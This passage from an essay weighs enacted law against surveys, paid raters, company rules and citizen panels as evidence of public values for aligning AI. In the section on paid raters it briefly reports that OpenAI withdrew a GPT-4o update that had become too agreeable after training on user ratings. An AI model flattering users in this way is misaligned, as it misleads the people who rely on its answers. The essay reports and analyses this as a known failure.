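| Check | Ban on theft | Tax exemption for wineries |
|---|---|---|
| Do people agree in this field? | Yes, very widely | There is little reason to expect it |
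| Who gains? | Almost everyone who owns anything | A few wineries, at a small cost to each taxpayer |
| How far would Easterbrook extend it? | To similar kinds of taking | No further than the text |
| Does the stated purpose fit? | Yes | Only if the exemption creates or saves jobs |
| Would today's legislature pass it? | Almost certainly | Probably, if the wineries still lobby |
| Has it survived a long public contest? | Hardly anyone has ever opposed it | Hardly anyone has ever noticed it |

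Most of the checks favour the theft ban and count against the winery equipment exemption. But both laws could pass the check about today's legislature, and neither has survived the kind of public contest that Eskridge and Ferejohn have in mind. Nobody campaigns to repeal either law, probably because people agree about theft and haven't noticed the exemption. We infer this from what we already know about people, though, not from the legal record.

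The checks also support the ban on theft more than they support details such as the dollar threshold for a felony. Virginia kept that threshold at $200 from 1980 until 2018, although consumer prices roughly tripled. An AI system could reasonably give the ban nearly full weight and use a survey to decide how serious it is to steal a bicycle.

The right correction for the wineries' exemption is usually to ignore it as evidence of what voters value, rather than to infer that they oppose it. Even if wineries would have obtained it whatever voters thought, many voters might be happy to subsidise rural jobs. An observer who finds a distortion learns that the law is poor evidence of what people value, but not what they would have chosen without the distortion.

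### Experiments with legal texts

AI developers already use legal material. Kolt and colleagues note that training datasets contain many statutes, court decisions and patents, that Anthropic took some of its early principles from Apple's terms of service, and that some filters on AI output use legal categories such as defamation and violent crime. None of this shows what the systems learned about values from law, because their training data also includes novels, news and online arguments.

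Experiments on AI and law mostly measure legal skill. Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) used Delaware court opinions to test whether models understood the duties a person owes when acting on someone else's behalf. An OpenAI model from 2020 answered 27% of the questions correctly, and a model from late 2022 answered 78% correctly. The improvement is large, but the test measured only how well the models understood one legal standard.

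In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Of these two factors, only sympathy had affected the judges' decisions. Changing the model's instructions did not make it decide more like the judges.

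One possible explanation is that judges give legal reasons in their opinions and rarely mention sympathy, so a system trained on the opinions learns the legal reasons. This matters for the proposal to infer values from court decisions, because if the judges' sympathy reflected something the public also cares about, the opinions may omit it, and careful parsing could not recover it.

Two other experiments from 2025 tested how models interpret rules. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether the ordinary meaning of a legal text covered particular situations. Changing the format of a question sometimes reversed the answer, and the models' judgements correlated only weakly to moderately with those of ordinary people. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues tried to make interpretation more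 consistent by rewriting ambiguous rules and by telling models which method of interpretation to use. Both changes increased agreement within a panel of interpreters on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Such agreement helps make behaviour predictable, but the interpreters could all agree on a reading the public would reject.

Current models are probably much better at interpreting law than the old ones used in these experiments, but that would not make them better at detecting which laws misrepresent what the public values. Kolt and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026 and found that few evaluations even measured whether AI systems comply with the law in their own work. Measuring whether a system can infer public values from law is a further step.

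The Pennsylvania study suggests a way to test this. Researchers could ask residents to rank a hundred offences, ask an AI system to predict the ranking from the state's laws and legislative records, and compare its accuracy with that of the official grades. If the system did better than the grades, it would have corrected some of the distortion. The survey would have to be new, because the system might have been trained on the published results of an old one. Researchers would also need a second system, trained on everything except law, to find out whether the first had learned people's values from legal texts or from its other training data. The test should include tax exemptions and licensing rules as well as crimes, since success on theft and assault alone would tell us little new.

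## Do surveys, human raters and company rules do better?

Nay argues that law is a better guide than the alternatives, so the argument depends on how good those alternatives are. The main ones are opinion surveys, the judgements of people paid to rate AI answers, the rules that AI companies write for their own models, and panels of ordinary citizens.

### Opinion surveys

Surveys ask people directly, so they can cover questions that no legislature has voted on and include people who can't vote, such as resident foreigners. But many people have no settled opinion to report. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews. If everyone had guessed, 50%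 would have done so.

Survey answers also depend on wording. In a 1940 experiment by Donald Rugg, 62% of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% would "forbid" them. In the General Social Survey of the mid-1980s, more than 60% thought the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while only about a quarter said the same of "welfare". Some respondents even judge laws that don't exist. About a third gave an opinion when George Bishop and colleagues asked about an invented Public Affairs Act.

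Some of this is random error. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that averaging a person's answers to many questions on one subject gives a much more stable measure of their views. Wording effects don't average out this way, because asking another thousand people about "welfare" would give the same low figure.

Legislators judge public opinion poorly, even though they can lose their seats for misreading it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 American state politicians and found that those of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One likely reason is that conservative voters contacted them more. *Inaccurate Politicians* (Walgrave and colleagues, 2023) found that politicians in four countries were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating what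 the public wanted. Nay argues that the risk of losing their seats gives legislators a reason to be accurate that survey respondents lack, since respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. But respondents have an easier task, because they only have to report their own views.

Nay's point is stronger for questions that take thought to answer well. Some Ohio residents liked the idea of a "three strikes" law but would not have given a particular offender life in prison. They had probably not considered such cases before they were asked the first question.

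Surveys also leave people out. The Pew Research Center's response rate for telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Pollsters can adjust for age or education, but not fully for the traits that make someone willing to answer. Online panels of volunteers are cheaper but often less reliable. In a 2022 test by Pew, 12% of volunteers under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated answers, so anyone with a stake in a result could now try to fill an online poll with fake respondents.

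### Paid raters

Companies have long trained AI models on human ratings. Raters choose the best of several answers to the same request. Companies train a second model to predict these choices, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The ratings show which answers people like to read, which is only indirect evidence of what they value.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that pairs of contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. Among those who filled in a questionnaire, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The contractors followed OpenAI's written instructions, so their choices partly reflected the company's views.

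Researchers have since recruited more widely. The PRISM dataset of 2024 contains about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 models. People with different backgrounds raised different subjects, and which model rated best depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted.

More raters would not help if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If someone asks whether to give up a job to care for a parent, for example, the four answers shown to a rater might all recommend balancing the parent's needs against one's own. A rater who thinks duty to parents comes first could not express that view by choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues therefore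 generated deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tried to record raters' reasons as well as their choices. They asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to contested requests, score criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Under the criteria, an answer loses points for helping the manager even if its advice is legal, a judgement that a legal text would not have supplied.

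When Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs. The gap suggests that people disagree a good deal and that averaging hides this disagreement. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

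Ratings also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable. The company had begun to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said can favour agreeable answers.

### Company rules

Written rules have an advantage over ratings because the public can read and debate a list of principles, but not the scattered choices of crowdworkers (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, so the method relies less on human ratings.

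The public can read OpenAI's rules for its models but has little part in writing them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee may comment or propose changes, and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, which the company credits with many changes, but they have no vote. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". That is a reasonable aim for a business, but it gives the drafters a reason to avoid whatever regulators might punish, whether or not the public minds it.

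Anthropic took advice from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the constitution it published in January 2026. The company had trained those models on its previous principles, so they were not independent advisers. Anthropic also hoped that outsiders would criticise the document, and some did. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, and a comment from the University of Oxford (2026) asks whether the document has a place for human rights. An article in Lawfare counts at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh in no fixed order, and asks whose ethics they are.

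Kolt and colleagues object that companies often choose such principles behind closed doors, with too little public input or scrutiny. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking only for himself, suggested that documents of this kind might one day go through official democratic processes. Government involvement could also distort the principles, since a company that wants government contracts might write its rules to please the party in power. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe growing federal interest in the values that models express, including executive orders and purchasing rules.

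Nay's argument about incentives applies to companies as well as legislators, because a company that misjudges its users can lose them. But the market gives most weight to those who spend most. If a bank pays for a million conversations a month, its wishes will probably count for more than those of the bank customers taking part in them.

Company rules can be updated without the delays of legislation. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Few legislatures could reorganise a whole code so easily. But nobody outside the company had to agree, so the reorganisation is weak evidence that the public's values had changed.

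### Public panels

A company can also ask the public to help write the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.

The researchers selected statements by their support across groups, not just their overall popularity. A program sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. This answers part of the objection in *Alignment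 as Jurisprudence* that the process amounts to majority rule. However, it protects only minorities that show up as a voting group. If 5% of participants were blind and otherwise voted like everyone else, the calculation would not give their objections extra weight.

The high cut-off also removes contested values, so the result shows what people agree on, much like the studies of crime that left out drugs and abortion. It is good evidence that Americans want honest chatbots, but it is little help on questions where the public is split.

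Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they measured and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) later found that models trained this way followed prohibitions well but struggled with positively worded principles, and the public's list leaned towards positive wording. The experiment's one lasting effect on Anthropic's products was a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which the company took from the public's list and gave to Claude in 2024.

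OpenAI has consulted similar numbers of people but kept the final decision. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the changes it made to its rules in February 2025. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked answers to between 5 and 20 requests, and a model ranked the same answers by the company's rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. But the model's earlier training included data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so the 80% may overstate how well the written rules match what people want.

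The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular groups or individuals and postponed allowing erotica for adults, although participants supported both. OpenAI may have been right, since participants judged single answers without considering mass political targeting or children's safety. But the published rules don't reflect participants' views on either question. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

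A survey can have many participants and still be unrepresentative. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Their answers can't represent people who avoid AI or can't afford it.

These exercises gave participants little chance to hear evidence and debate it before deciding. Citizens' assemblies provide that chance, but their record of matching public opinion is mixed. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly of 99 citizens voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. The following year, 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban, knowing that the government planned to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In British Columbia in 2004, an assembly backed a new voting system by 146 votes to 7, but only 58% of voters supported it in the referendum the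 next year. Assembly members had spent months studying the subject, unlike most voters. An assembly is therefore better evidence of what people would want after study than of what they want now.

### Whether the alternatives share law's distortions

Every alternative to law has some version of law's main faults, though not to the same degree.

| Source | Who can slant it | How well it keeps up | Who tends to be missing |
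|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted law | Organised interests, especially on obscure questions | Often decades behind | People without a vote |
| Opinion surveys | Whoever pays for and words the questions | Dates quickly, but cheap to repeat | People who don't answer |
| Paid raters | The company that writes the instructions and supplies the answers | Needs new ratings as models and users change | People outside the hiring pool |
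| Company rules | The company and its largest customers | Quick to revise | Nearly everyone outside the company |
| Public panels | The organiser, who chooses the questions and edits the results | Dates quickly and costs more to repeat | People whom the organiser screens out |

Company rules are the weakest of the three as evidence of what the public values. Companies have an interest in what their rules say and can adopt them without anyone else's agreement, whereas even a legislature captured by special interests has to hold a vote.

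Panels can exclude people just as voting laws can, though usually for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because such participants had caused data problems in trials. They also could not balance the sample by race using the recruitment firm's data. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, but two-thirds of them lived outside the United States, so they included many people who are affected by American law and cannot vote in American elections.

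### Why two sources can be better than one

As in the earlier example of law and novels, a second source helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose an observer wants to know whether most adults in a country would let employers read workers' private messages, and initially puts the probability at 50%. A survey and a panel of raters are each right 80% of the time, and both indicate that most adults would allow it. How confident the observer should now be depends on how often the two sources are wrong together.

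| Evidence | Chance of this result if most would allow it | Chance if most would not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Both, with independent errors | 64% | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| Both, with three-quarters of errors shared | 75% | 15% | 5 | 83% |
| Both, with all errors shared | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

If a survey and a panel are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, they are wrong together only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so their agreement is strong evidence. If both recruited from the same website, whose members are mostly young small-business owners, they would be wrong together more often, and the panel would add little to the survey. The panel would add nothing if the two shared all their errors.

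Surveys, human raters and company rules often share errors. The *CoVal* criteria came from the same people as OpenAI's 2025 exercise, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. If a company's raters follow its written rules, an observer learns little more from their approval of an answer that fits the rules than from the rules themselves.

Law and surveys make a better pair because their errors have different sources, such as lobbying in the case of statutes and badly worded questions in the case of surveys. Suppose the survey has a ratio of 4 and a statute has 1.5, the figure for middle-income Americans in Gilens's data. If both indicate that most people would let employers read the messages, and their errors are independent, the odds are six to one, so the observer should be 86% confident. If the statute allows it but the survey finds most people opposed, the observer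 should be about 73% confident in the survey's result.

Even this pair is not fully independent. A long advertising campaign by employers could sway both legislators and survey respondents, and some people may tell a pollster that a practice is acceptable because they know it is legal.
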